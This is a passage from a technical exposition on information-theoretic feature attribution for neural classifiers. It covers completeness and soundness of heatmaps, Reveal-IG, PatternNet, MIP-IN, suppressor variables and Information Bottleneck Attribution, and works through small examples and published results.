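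With a fixed rule, the three conditions can also be impossible to satisfy together. In the original two-pixel AND network, a complete and minimal S takes two values, one for "dark" and one for "bright". Subtracting the same signal from the three dark images leaves three different distractors, while the single bright image leaves one. That distractor can match at most one of the other three, so D still carries at least 0.311 bits about the output, and the exact properties are too strict even for this small network.

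### One copy or all of them

When evidence is duplicated, the distractor D carries no information about the output only if the source signal S keeps every copy, including the redundant ones. In the copy network, an S that keeps only A carries the full bit about the output, but D then contains B, which carries the same bit, so S must keep both.

Minimality allows S to keep both copies here, since a second exact copy adds no information about the image. Achille and Soatto stress that a minimal representation may still have many dimensions. But copies in photographs are rarely exact. Suppose a network distinguishes two breeds of dog, and each photograph shows two dogs of the same breed, each facing left or right at random. The breed is 1 bit. A source signal that shows one whole dog holds 2 bits about the photograph, the breed and the direction that dog faces. A source signal that shows both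 dogs holds 3 bits, because it adds the second dog's direction, so emptying the distractor moves S further from minimality.

The problem is worse in real photographs, where tracks, a platform and a plume of smoke all make "locomotive" more likely. Requiring the distractor to hold no information about the output could therefore force S to keep nearly the whole scene. This requirement is also not enough by itself. In XOR, a distractor that contains only B meets it, but a source signal that contains only A also holds no information about the output.

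Methods that search for a mask over the image make a related distinction. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) refer to the *smallest sufficient region*, which preserves the prediction on its own, and the *smallest destroying region*, whose removal ruins it. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the label, the smallest sufficient region contains one dog and the smallest destroying region contains both.

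Tests on tabular data show that different methods can do best on these goals. Murphy and Shrestha trained a small network to predict Californian house prices and took each method's top 20% of features. When they kept only those features, the ones chosen by KernelSHAP, an approximation of SHAP, preserved the prediction best, changing it by an average of 0.448 standard deviations. The change was 0.905 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. When they replaced the top features instead, SmoothGrad's choice changed the prediction more, by 1.399 against 1.018 for KernelSHAP.

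When several inputs carry the same evidence, whether an explanation should include one or all of them depends on its purpose. One is enough to check that the network had adequate grounds for its prediction, and it keeps the explanation shorter. Someone who wants to prevent a lending model from using ethnicity needs to see every proxy for it, because removing one leaves the others in place. A single score or mask can't serve both purposes when evidence is duplicated, so the description of a method should state which purpose the method serves.

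Training can also reward the selection of an uninformative feature. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) discusses a 2019 scheme in which a selector sends part of an image to a cooperative classifier and the rest to an adversarial one, aiming for only the cooperative classifier to succeed. The paper constructs a set of 14 images on which this goes wrong. The first class has six images with a different single fruit in each, plus one image of six fish. The second class has six images with a different single fish in each, plus one image of all six fruits. Each fruit and each fish appears once in each class, so its presence gives no information about the class. But the selector can send a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, which works on 12 of the 14 images and leaves the adversarial classifier nothing to use.

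### Additive completeness and Reveal-IG

Additive completeness, the property of Integrated Gradients, is quite different. It concerns only the sum of the scores a_i:

Σ a_i = f(x) − f(x′),

where x′ is the reference input. With two features, as Murphy and Shrestha point out, the equation fixes a₁ + a₂ and leaves a₁ − a₂ free. Giving the entire difference to an unused corner pixel also satisfies it. Integrated Gradients doesn't do this, because an unused pixel has a zero gradient all along the path, but that is a separate property of the method.

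Additive completeness doesn't imply informational completeness. In the one-pixel network from the first section, Integrated Gradients gives a white pixel a score of zero, which is the correct sum, even though the output depends only on that pixel.

Murphy and Shrestha's Reveal-IG lies between the two approaches. It reveals information about the input gradually, but its scores still add up to a change in output. Integrated Gradients moves a single image from the reference to the photograph. Reveal-IG moves a probability distribution over images, which starts broad and narrows around the photograph. Each colour value i of each pixel has an independent normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. At every point on the path, the method considers the network's expected output,

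G(θ) = E[f(z)], with z drawn from the distribution q_θ,

where θ contains all the means and variances. The path starts at μ_i = 0 and σ_i = 1 (in standardised pixel units) and ends at μ_i = x_i and σ_i = 0.25. With ℓ_i = log σ_i², the score of input i is

a_i = ∫₀¹ [ (∂G/∂μ_i)(dμ_i/dt) + (∂G/∂ℓ_i)(dℓ_i/dt) ] dt.

The first term is the part of the input's score that comes from the change in its mean, and the second is the part that comes from the reduction in its uncertainty. The scores add up to G(θ_end) − G(θ_start) by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

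In the one-pixel network, whose logit is (x − ½)², the expected logit is (μ − ½)² + σ². For a white pixel, the path runs from μ = 0 and σ = 1 to μ = 1 and σ = 0.25, so the expected logit falls from 1.25 to 0.3125. The pixel's score is therefore −0.9375 instead of zero, entirely because σ shrinks. But the network's actual logit for white is 0.25. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that their scores explain the expected output at the end of the path, where some noise remains, and not exactly the output for the photograph.

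The scores are not in bits either, since they measure how reducing σ for each pixel affects the expected logit. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.25 lowers the entropy of a normal distribution by 2 bits, and this reduction is the same for every colour value of every pixel, whether or not the network uses it.

Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and with ViT-B/16, a transformer network. The table compares it with the best of seven other gradient methods on each test. Guided IG, Blur-IG and IDG are variants of Integrated Gradients. The first two tests measure how quickly the logit rises when the highest-ranked pixels are restored to a blurred image, or falls when they are blurred in the original. The third measures how much of the positive score lies on the object. The last, Sensitivity-n, measures how well the summed scores of a random set of pixels predict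 the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. Higher values are better on every test.

| Test | Reveal-IG, ResNet-50 | Best other method | Reveal-IG, ViT-B/16 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by size of score | 0.196 | 0.199 (Blur-IG) | 0.377 | 0.366 (Blur-IG) |
| Ranking by positive score | 0.234 | 0.104 (Guided IG) | 0.495 | 0.269 (Blur-IG) |
| Positive score on the object | 0.596 | 0.614 (IDG) | 0.555 | 0.536 (IDG) |
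| Sensitivity-n | 0.080 | 0.036 (Guided IG) | 0.081 | 0.034 (Guided IG) |

Reveal-IG clearly does better when the sign of a score matters. When scores are ranked by size, it matches Blur-IG within the reported margins of error. Sensitivity-n values are low, with even the leading method reaching only 0.08. Additive completeness guarantees the sum of the scores over all pixels, but the sum over a smaller set may predict the effect of removing that set very poorly.

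Murphy and Shrestha also used simple functions of two inputs to study how the path affects the scores. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle while computing scores for a fixed point far from it. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line between the reference and that point. The Reveal-IG scores also changed, but less, because the method's early distributions average over a wide region.

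On tabular data, Reveal-IG did not consistently outperform KernelSHAP or replacing one feature at a time, though its scores were more stable under small changes to the input. It is also slower than Integrated Gradients, taking about 1.1 seconds per explanation for ResNet-50 compared with 0.165 seconds.

### Completeness and soundness of heatmaps

Gupta and colleagues take "completeness" from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and *sound* if it can't prove a false one. They treat a heatmap as a proof that the network gives the input x the label a. To check the proof, they keep the highest-ranked pixels of the photograph, turn the rest grey and record the network's probability for a. Averaging this over every possible number of kept pixels gives g(x,a,m) for a heatmap m. If f(x,a) is the probability for the full photograph, the method is α-complete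 and β-sound when

α f(x,a) ≤ g(x,a,m) ≤ f(x,a)/β.

Both α and β are at most 1, and values near 1 are best. This test requires a heatmap for every label, whereas the usual tests examine only the predicted label.

In one of their examples, the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compared an earlier method by Phang and others with two versions of their own, which differ in how strongly they penalise ragged masks. The last two columns give the worse of the two labels' scores.

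| Heatmap | g for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and others | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

Weak smoothing scores best on completeness. But its heatmap for "desktop computer" more than doubles the probability that the network gave to that label, so the evidence for the computer looks much stronger than it is.

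The distortion can be far larger. A network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001 for a photograph of a bird, but Gupta and colleagues found a mask that raised the average probability of "frog" to 0.71 by hiding parts of the photograph. To see why this is possible, consider a linear classifier whose four inputs contribute +3, +2, −1 and −1, where a positive sum means class 1. The full sum is +3. A mask that keeps only the first two inputs "proves" class 1, but one that keeps only the last two gives −2 and "proves" the opposite class. Restricting which masks are allowed helps, because an arbitrary mask can pick out the negative inputs wherever they are. Gupta and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier's inputs are in random order and the mask must be an unbroken stretch of suitable length, then with high probability some stretch proves the correct class and none proves the wrong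 one.

Gupta and colleagues found the same benefit on 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. With smoothing and a low-resolution mask, their method scored 0.84 on both completeness and soundness. With a full-resolution mask, completeness rose to 0.86 but soundness fell to 0.58. However, a method can score well on soundness without explaining anything. Random heatmaps scored 0.69, and the method of Phang and others scored 0.84 by returning the same heatmap for every label. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend their criteria as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to use.

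Deng and colleagues' formulas do not include soundness, which limits what a misleading signal could achieve. Minimality limits only how much information the source signal holds. If someone reads the class from the corner pixel, a method that writes the correct class there is minimal and perfectly complete. It is also completely unsound, because writing "frog" there would convince the same reader that any photograph shows a frog.

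Wäldchen and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee in bits. In their system, a helpful selector shows the classifier part of an input to support the correct class, and a hostile selector shows it a part chosen to support the wrong one. The classifier doesn't know which selector it is dealing with, and may answer "don't know". For two classes, let ε_c be the largest error rate in either class with the helpful selector, and let ε_s be the hostile selector's highest success rate in either class. The *precision* P is the average probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

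P ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

Here B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α measures how successful the hostile selector is at finding the same features, relative to the helpful one. The factor κ measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes, and is 6 for the fruit and fish images. If P is at least ½, the features then carry on average at least H(L) − H_b(P) of information about the true label L, where H_b(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability P.

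With two equally common classes, κ = α = 1 and both error rates at 5%, P is at least 0.9 and the features carry at least 0.531 bits. If the hostile selector always succeeds, the bound on P falls to 0.44, which is below chance and guarantees no information, even though the classifier is still right 95% of the time with the helpful selector. With κ = 6 and both error rates back at 5%, the guarantee is only about 0.13 bits. This dependence on κ is the main weakness of the result, because Wäldchen and colleagues have no way to confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. On pairs of MNIST digits, the bound stayed below the measured precision when they assumed that κ and α are moderate.

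They also tested whether soundness can expose a deliberately misleading explanation. On census records, they trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised the helpful selector for showing the sex column. Without a soundness requirement, the selector showed education for men and working hours for women, so its choice of column revealed the person's sex. When they required soundness of at least 90%, the selector went back to showing the sex column. A heavier penalty made it hide the column again, but the classifier's accuracy dropped to 0.45 and the discrimination stopped.

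## Inverting the network to recover the informative part

Completeness and minimality describe a good source signal but not how to find one. A network discards information between the photograph and the logit, so running it backwards cannot recover the original photograph, but it may still recover the part that varies with the output. PatternNet (Kindermans et al., 2017) does this with a statistical estimate for each layer. In the Mutual Information Preserving Inverse Network (MIP-IN), Deng and colleagues train an inverse for each layer and justify it with information theory.

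### A signal mixed with noise

The example behind PatternNet is a linear network with two inputs,

x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e,

where y is the signal and e is noise that is independent of it. One can think of x₁ as a microphone that records a speaker in a noisy room and x₂ as a second microphone that records only the noise. Since y = x₁ − x₂, a network with weights (1, −1) outputs the signal exactly.

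Suppose y and e are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that both have a variance of 1. The two inputs then get these scores:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the network | 1 | −1 |
| Signal direction, Cov(x,y)/Var(y) | 1 | 0 |
| Information about y alone, in bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| Information once the other input is known, in bits | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley score, in bits | 0.75 | 0.25 |

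If y and e are normally distributed with variance 1, the two inputs still carry 0.5 and 0 bits on their own, but the total is infinite because the output is then continuous and has no noise.

The weights show how to compute the output from the inputs. The signal direction, a = Cov(x,y)/Var(y), shows how much each input changes, on average, when the output changes by one unit. PatternNet uses the signal direction, which gives the source signal s = ay = (y, 0) and the distractor d = (e, e). This split is ideal by the standards of the previous section because s determines the output and contains nothing else, and d is independent of the output. But s₁ carries a full bit about the output, while x₁ carries only half a bit because it also contains the noise e. A heatmap of s therefore shows where the signal is, but not how much an observer could learn about the output from each input.

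Any other s with s₁ − s₂ = y reproduces the output equally well. For instance, s = (0, −y) is also complete and minimal by Deng and colleagues' formulas, but its distractor, (y + e, y + e), still carries half a bit about the output. The even split s = (y/2, −y/2) is worse, because its distractor is two copies of e + y/2, and each of the four possible values of that sum determines y. Only the signal direction leaves a distractor that carries no information about the output.

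### Is the noise input important?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that popular methods give to *suppressor variables* like x₂ in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. A suppressor variable has no statistical relation to the target but improves the prediction when combined with other inputs. In their version, the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation c, and the best weights are proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂). With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in absolute value than the informative input's. Wilming and colleagues note that it can be more than twice as large, so looking only at the top-ranked inputs does not solve the problem.

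Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. So did LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs near one input. In the microphone example with y = e = 1, Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −1. The signal direction was one of the few methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, which Wilming and colleagues attribute to its use of correlations in the data.

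Whether zero is the right score depends on what the score is for. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two senses of importance, influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the target. The noise microphone is important only in the first sense. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that this matters for fairness, because a high score on a protected attribute may only mean that the model removes variance related to that attribute from other inputs.

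Suppose an exam result, x₁, depends on skill, y, and on a disadvantage tied to ethnicity, e, which x₂ records. A model that outputs x₁ − x₂ satisfies demographic parity, because its output carries no information about e. A regulator who checks for parity would therefore want x₂ to score zero. But if an engineer deleted x₂ because of that score, the best guess at y from x₁ alone would be wrong a quarter of the time.

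The second input's score of zero also depends on how well the network removes the noise. With weights (1, −0.5), the output is y + e/2 and the signal direction becomes (1.2, 0.4). The second input now gets a positive score because some of its noise remains in the output. This is correct for an attribution of the network's output, but it means PatternNet does not in general identify which inputs are related to the true label.

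### From mutual information to squared error

Deng and colleagues start from their ideal objective, which makes I(X;S) as close as possible to I(X;Y), and turn it into something a computer can minimise. They first restrict the source signal to a function of the output, S = g(Y). Minimality then follows from the data processing inequality. The remaining task is to make I(X;S) as large as possible. Since

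I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S)

and H(X) is fixed by the data, this is the same as minimising H(X|g(Y)), the uncertainty about the photograph that remains once the source signal is known.

This objective does not rule out the corner pixel of the previous section, because any g that maps different outputs to different signals leaves the same uncertainty, H(X|Y). Any preference for one picture over another must come from the next steps.

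The next step uses Fano's inequality, which links uncertainty to the chance of guessing wrongly:

H(X|S) ≤ H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂(N − 1).

Here P_e is the probability that the best guess of the photograph from S is wrong, N is the number of possible photographs, and H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. A lower error probability gives a lower upper bound on H(X|S), so Deng and colleagues look for a g that reconstructs the photograph well.

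But exact reconstruction almost never happens. If a network sorts a million equally likely photographs evenly into 1,000 classes, and Y is the winning class, then 1,000 photographs share each value of Y, and even the best guess at the photograph is wrong 99.9% of the time. Fano's inequality then limits the remaining uncertainty about the photograph to 19.92 bits, while the true value is 9.97 bits. Since the uncertainty before seeing the class is 19.93 bits, the bound cannot distinguish a source signal that carries all the information about the class from one that carries almost none.

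Deng and colleagues then replace the error probability with the squared error E‖X − g(Y)‖², which a nearly correct reconstruction can reduce even if it is never exact. They justify this by assuming normal distributions. There is a way to connect squared error to information without that assumption. If ε is the average squared error per input neuron and n is the number of input neurons, then for continuous values

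h(X|S) ≤ (n/2) log₂(2πe ε),

where h is the continuous version of entropy and the e next to π is the base of the natural logarithm. This holds for any distribution, so reducing the squared error does lower a ceiling on the uncertainty. But the ceiling equals the true uncertainty only if the errors are normal, have equal variance, and are independent of each other and of S. Errors in neighbouring pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated, so the ceiling can be far too high.

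Under squared error, the best reconstruction from Y alone is the average of all photographs that produce that output. If Y is the winning class, the source signal for a locomotive is the average of all photographs that the network labels "locomotive". Pixels contribute to the signal if their average brightness differs between outputs, and any other kind of information is lost.

### Inverting one layer at a time

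A photograph is too complicated to reconstruct from its logits in one step, so MIP-IN works backwards through the network and fits a separate inverse for each layer.

For a dense layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, the best linear inverse has a closed form. If the layer computes y = Wᵀx, the inverse that minimises the squared error is s = Vy with

V = Cov(x,y) Cov(y,y)⁻¹,

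after subtracting the averages from x and y. For a single logit this is Cov(x,y)/Var(y), PatternNet's signal direction. With several outputs, the inverse matrix also accounts for the correlations between them.

With this inverse, WᵀV = I, the identity matrix, so passing s through the layer returns the same outputs. If the layer's inputs are jointly normal, the distractor is also independent of the outputs, because jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The split is then as good as PatternNet's split of the two microphones.

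Without normality, the distractor can keep all the information about the output. Let x₁ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let x₂ = x₁² − x₁, and let a linear layer add them, so that the output y is x₁². The first input determines the output and so carries all 0.918 bits of information about it, while the second carries only 0.252 bits. But Cov(x₁,y) is zero and the signal direction is (0, 1), so the entire attribution goes to the less informative input. Apart from constants, the distractor is (x₁, −x₁), which still determines the output. Even in a single linear layer, then, an input with a zero score can carry information about the output.

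A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one output at each position. The matrix for a closed-form inverse of this layer would be enormous, so MIP-IN instead learns transposed filters, which spread each output value back over the patch it came from. Training adjusts these filters to reduce the squared error. Each filter is the same at every position, so the learned inverse is generally more restricted than the best linear one.

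Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small block and discard its position. MIP-IN records this position, called a switch, during the forward pass and puts the value back there when inverting the network. It also records which ReLU units were active for the photograph and sets the signal to zero at the others. The switches and ReLU masks adapt the source signal to the individual photograph.

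### The cost of the switches and masks

The switches and masks depend on the photograph, so the source signal is now a function of the recorded positions and units as well as Y. The data processing inequality then shows only that the signal carries no more information than all of these together, so the argument for minimality no longer applies.

A small network shows why the masks are needed and how they affect minimality. Its input x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and it computes |x| as the sum of two ReLU units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit.

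Inverting the output layer by regression gives y/2 for each unit, because each unit contributes half of the output on average. Inverting the first layer then subtracts the second unit from the first, since x is the difference between them. The result is y/2 − y/2 = 0 for every input, so without a mask, this source signal carries no information and completeness fails entirely.

With the mask, only the active unit passes its value down. A positive x now gives y/2 and a negative x gives −y/2, so the source signal is x/2. This signal carries the full bit of information about the output, but it also includes the sign of x, which the network discarded. I(X;S) is therefore 2 bits, twice what a minimal signal would carry.

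Switches have the same effect. When a pooling layer reduces a block of four values to the largest one, the switch can add up to 2 bits about which of the four it was. These may be the most useful bits for a person reading a heatmap, since they show where in the block the evidence was. But they come from the recorded forward pass, not the output, so Deng and colleagues' information-theoretic argument does not cover them.

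The minimality condition can also be read with Y as Deng and colleagues' output Φ(X), which for a classifier is a list of logits. If no two photographs in a collection give exactly the same logits, the logits identify the photograph and I(X;Y) equals H(X). Every source signal, including the whole photograph, then satisfies I(X;S) ≤ I(X;Y), so minimality excludes nothing. Under the other reading, where Y is the winning class, the masks can break minimality.

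The masks also cause some informative inputs to receive zero attribution. PatternAttribution, a method related to PatternNet, multiplies each weight by the corresponding signal direction. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) tested it on a network whose output rises with the signal and then stays flat. PatternAttribution correctly gave the noise input zero attribution, but on the flat part it also gave the signal input zero, because the gradient there is zero. Integrated Gradients gave attribution to both the signal and the noise, so the paper proposed combining the two methods.

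MIP-IN's ReLU mask would cause the same failure in a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ + x₂). When x₁ − x₂ is above 1, the only hidden unit is inactive, so the mask blocks the signal and both inputs score zero, even though the output is at its maximum because of the difference between them.

### A score without a unit

For a given photograph, the switches and masks are fixed, so every remaining step is a multiplication by weights. MIP-IN multiplies the inverse weights of all the layers and uses the product for each input neuron as that neuron's attribution score. It does not compute mutual information for individual inputs.

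These scores depend on the units of the input. Suppose we change the units of the first input in the microphone example so that its values are ten times larger, and reduce the network's weight for it to 0.1 to compensate. The output is the same for every recording, and x₁ still carries 0.5 bits, but the signal direction changes from (1, 0) to (10, 0). This matters more for a table with columns in euros and years than for photographs, where all pixels share a brightness scale.

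A score can also stay the same while the information changes. Raising the variance of the noise e from 1 to 99 leaves the signal direction at (1, 0), because the noise does not affect the average change in x₁ per unit of output. But for normal distributions, the information x₁ carries on its own falls from 0.5 to about 0.007 bits.

In the linear case with normal distributions, the signal direction is easy to convert to bits. An input alone carries −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits about the output, where ρ is the correlation between the two and equals the signal direction multiplied by the ratio of the output's standard deviation to the input's. A correlation of 0.707 gives the 0.5 bits in the example. This conversion can't be used in a deep network with masks and switches, because the product of many layers' weights is not a regression weight between the input and the output.

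PatternAttribution avoids the problem of scale. In the rescaled example, it multiplies the weight 0.1 by the signal direction 10, so x₁ still gets a score of 1. For a single linear output, the scores add up to 1 and measure shares of the output's variance rather than bits, although a share can be negative. Wilming and colleagues warn that Deep Taylor Decomposition, the framework from which PatternAttribution derives, can produce almost any explanation in more complex networks, depending on the reference points it uses.

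### The measured completeness

Deng and colleagues tested completeness by comparing the network's logit for the source signal with its logit for the original input. On three small models, the logit changed by an average of 10.1%, 16.5% and 21.1%. Counting only decreases, the averages were 2.6%, 2.3% and 10.6%. If the second set counts increases as zero, most of the change in the first two models, and about half in the third, came from source signals that raised the logit. The inversion may have raised it by removing evidence against the class.

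These changes are fairly small for a signal that has passed backwards through several layers, so the network responds to the source signal much as it does to the original. However, they do not measure how much information the signal keeps. In the network that computes |x|, the masked source signal is x/2. Feeding it back halves the output, even though x/2 identifies the input perfectly.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a network's logit for the winning class averages 20 across photographs and typically differs from that average by 2. A source signal that always produced a logit of 20 would change the logit by about 10% on average but carry no information about it. A reader would have to know how much the logits vary between inputs to interpret a change of 10.1%.

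The test also checks only the source signal, not the distractor. All three splits of the two microphones return exactly the right output, so all three would pass with a change of 0%, even though one leaves half a bit of information in the distractor and another leaves a full bit. A closer check of the definition would train a new model only on distractors and measure how well it predicts the original network's output.

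Deng and colleagues did not measure minimality. They argued for it from the data processing inequality, but the masks and switches leave a gap in that argument that no experiment fills.

### On ImageNet, 49 positions

For ImageNet photographs, Deng and colleagues stopped the inversion at an internal feature map with 512 channels of 7 by 7 values and enlarged the result to the size of the photograph, so the scores were not computed for individual input neurons. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 49 positions corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the differences in score between neighbouring pixels come from the enlargement. Such a map can show that the evidence lies towards the left of the frame, but not whether the network used a locomotive's chimney or the sky just behind it.

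Stopping early also means that the method scores features rather than pixels. Each value in the feature map combines information from many pixels, and convolutional layers can move information between positions. A high score at one position means that the feature there varies with the output. It is a separate assumption that the pixels directly underneath supplied that information, and the completeness figures from the small models do not test it.

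### Why a good picture is weak evidence

Methods that pass scores backwards through a network often produce sharp outlines of the object, which makes them look trustworthy. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why four of these methods can produce such outlines even when the network has learned nothing. They prove that the backward pass of such a method returns approximately the input when the network has one hidden layer, random weights and enough hidden units.

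Each hidden unit has a vector of weights, and a ReLU unit is active only if its vector points to the same side as the input. An ordinary gradient adds up the vectors of the active units with both positive and negative signs, which largely cancel. The four methods drop the terms that point away from the input. The remaining terms all point to the input's side, and with enough random vectors their sum points in nearly the same direction as the input. Randomising the weights changes the network's decisions but not this alignment, so the heatmap hardly changes.

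MIP-IN is not one of the four, and the theorem does not apply to it directly. Its ReLU masks are the same as those of the ordinary gradient, and masks alone don't produce the effect. But MIP-IN trains its inverse weights to reconstruct each layer's input, so it optimises partly for resemblance to the photograph. A recognisable locomotive in the source signal is therefore poor evidence that the network relied on the locomotive. Deng and colleagues' tests of localisation and class sensitivity provide more direct evidence about what the network relied on than the pictures do.

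### Patterns without an inverse network

More recent work keeps the signal direction but drops the backward pass. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes PatternLocal, which starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input, such as the one LIME provides. The approximation's weights, like the weights (1, −1) for the two microphones, wrongly credit inputs that only cancel noise. PatternLocal therefore uses data near the input to estimate how each feature varies with the approximation's output, giving closer data more weight. It does this on a simplified, lower-dimensional version of the input, because estimating covariances for every pixel from a small neighbourhood would be unreliable.

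This avoids the switches and masks and allows an input to be a suppressor in one region and informative in another, but it also makes the score depend on the chosen neighbourhood. In the network that computes |x|, data around x = 2 give a signal direction of 1, and data around x = −2 give −1. A neighbourhood that covers both sides of zero evenly gives a signal direction of 0, even though x determines the output everywhere.

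## Adding noise and counting the bits that pass

MIP-IN's scores have no unit because the method does not measure information. Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), the 2020 method of Schulz and colleagues, measures it by adding noise of known strength inside the network. Wen and colleagues note that a deterministic layer with continuous outputs can carry infinite information about its input, so a count without noise would not be useful. Noise blurs each value so that only a finite amount of information gets through, and a simple formula gives an upper limit on that amount.

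### A noise bottleneck in a trained network

IBA keeps the trained network as it is and inserts a noise bottleneck after one of its middle layers. In ResNet-50, that layer describes a photograph by a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 512 values at each, which makes 401,408 *features*. If R stands for the features of a photograph, the bottleneck passes on

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Each feature has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only the noise ε. The noise is normally distributed with the feature's mean μ and variance σ² across photographs, so the later layers still receive values in their usual range. At intermediate values of λ, Z matches the feature's usual distribution only roughly. For example, if λ is ½ for every photograph, Z has variance σ²/2, with σ²/4 from the signal and σ²/4 from the noise.

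For one photograph and one target class, IBA looks for the values of λ that minimise

L = L_CE + β L_I.

The cross-entropy L_CE is the negative log of the probability the network gives the target class when it receives Z, and L_I estimates the information that passes. A larger β blocks more information. This is the bottleneck objective from the first section, with cross-entropy in place of I(Z;Y). A single photograph with a fixed target leaves no uncertainty about Y to reduce, so L_CE constrains the search and does not measure information.

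The search starts with λ at 0.993 everywhere, which lets almost everything through, and takes ten gradient steps. At each step, the network processes ten copies of the photograph with different noise. IBA also blurs the mask of λ values during the search, because layers that skip some positions otherwise leave a grid pattern in it. To draw the heatmap, IBA adds up the information in the 512 features at each position and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the photograph. Schulz and colleagues also trained a separate network, the Readout Bottleneck, to predict the mask without a new search for each photograph, but they recommend the search because it performed better.

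The cross-entropy term rewards a high probability for the target class, even if the intact network gave that class a low one. ResNet-50 labelled 76% of the test photographs correctly without masks and 98.4% with masks fitted at β = 10/k, where k is the number of features. The masks had removed evidence for the wrong classes, which corrected most of the network's errors. The Readout Bottleneck, which predicts its mask without the label, reached 66.0% at the same β. A fitted heatmap therefore shows which regions can give the network enough evidence for the chosen class. If the network misclassified the photograph, a heatmap for the correct class does not explain the network's prediction.

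### Why the information term is an upper bound

The information that gets through the bottleneck is

I(R;Z) = E_R[ D_KL(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z)) ],

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the second section and E_R is the average over photographs. P(Z|R) is easy to write down, because once the features are known the only randomness left is the added noise. P(Z), the distribution of Z over all photographs, is out of reach, since calculating it would mean integrating over every possible feature map. IBA replaces it with a simpler distribution Q(Z), in which every feature is normal with mean μ and variance σ² and independent of the others.

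The effect of this replacement follows from one line of algebra:

log [p(z|r)/p(z)] = log [p(z|r)/q(z)] − log [p(z)/q(z)].

Averaging both sides over r and z gives

I(R;Z) = E_R[ D_KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z)) ] − D_KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

The first term on the right is L_I. A divergence is never negative, so L_I is at least as large as I(R;Z), no matter how poor an approximation Q is.

For example, if a single feature is normally distributed and λ = ½ for every photograph, signal and noise are equally strong and the true information is 0.5 bits. L_I is higher, at 0.639 bits. The error of 0.139 bits is the divergence of Z's real distribution from Q, which has twice the variance.

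Correlated features make the error much worse. If two features are exact copies and each gets its own noise, L_I doubles to 1.28 bits, but the true information rises only to 0.79 bits because the second copy mostly repeats the first. With 100 copies, L_I is 64 bits and the true information is 3.3 bits.

### What one activation costs

Since both P(Z|R) and Q are normal, the score of a single feature has a closed form. If its value for the photograph is r, the score in nats is

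−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²(r − μ)²/σ²] − ½.

Dividing by ln 2 gives bits:

| λ | Activation at its mean | Activation two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.75 | 1.32 | 2.95 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |

As λ approaches 1, the score grows without limit.

The last column is higher because an observer learns more from an unusual value. Someone who knows only the feature's usual distribution expects Z to lie near μ. If the activation is average, Z does fall near μ, in a narrower range than expected, and the observer gains 0.46 bits at λ = 0.5. If the activation is two standard deviations away, Z also tends to fall where the observer thought it less likely to be, which raises the gain to 1.18 bits. An average activation would need λ = 0.72 to reach that amount.

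Two positions in a heatmap can thus have different scores even though the bottleneck treats them identically. The search partly corrects for this because letting unusual activations through incurs a larger penalty, so it tends to block them unless they help the prediction. But an ordinary activation that matters just as much as an unusual one will still get a lower score.

At the starting value of λ, this formula gives an average of 5.0 nats (7.2 bits) per feature, but Schulz and colleagues list 2.5 for ResNet-50, without a unit. Noise with a variance of (1 − λ)σ² instead of (1 − λ)²σ² would give exactly 2.5 nats, so their experiments may have used slightly different noise from that in the equation. This doesn't affect the argument for the bound, but the published values don't reliably give the exact number of bits.

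### What a zero guarantees

The formula gives zero only for λ = 0, when the later layers receive only noise in place of the feature. If the network still predicts the target class, it can do so without that feature. Schulz and colleagues therefore guarantee that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction.

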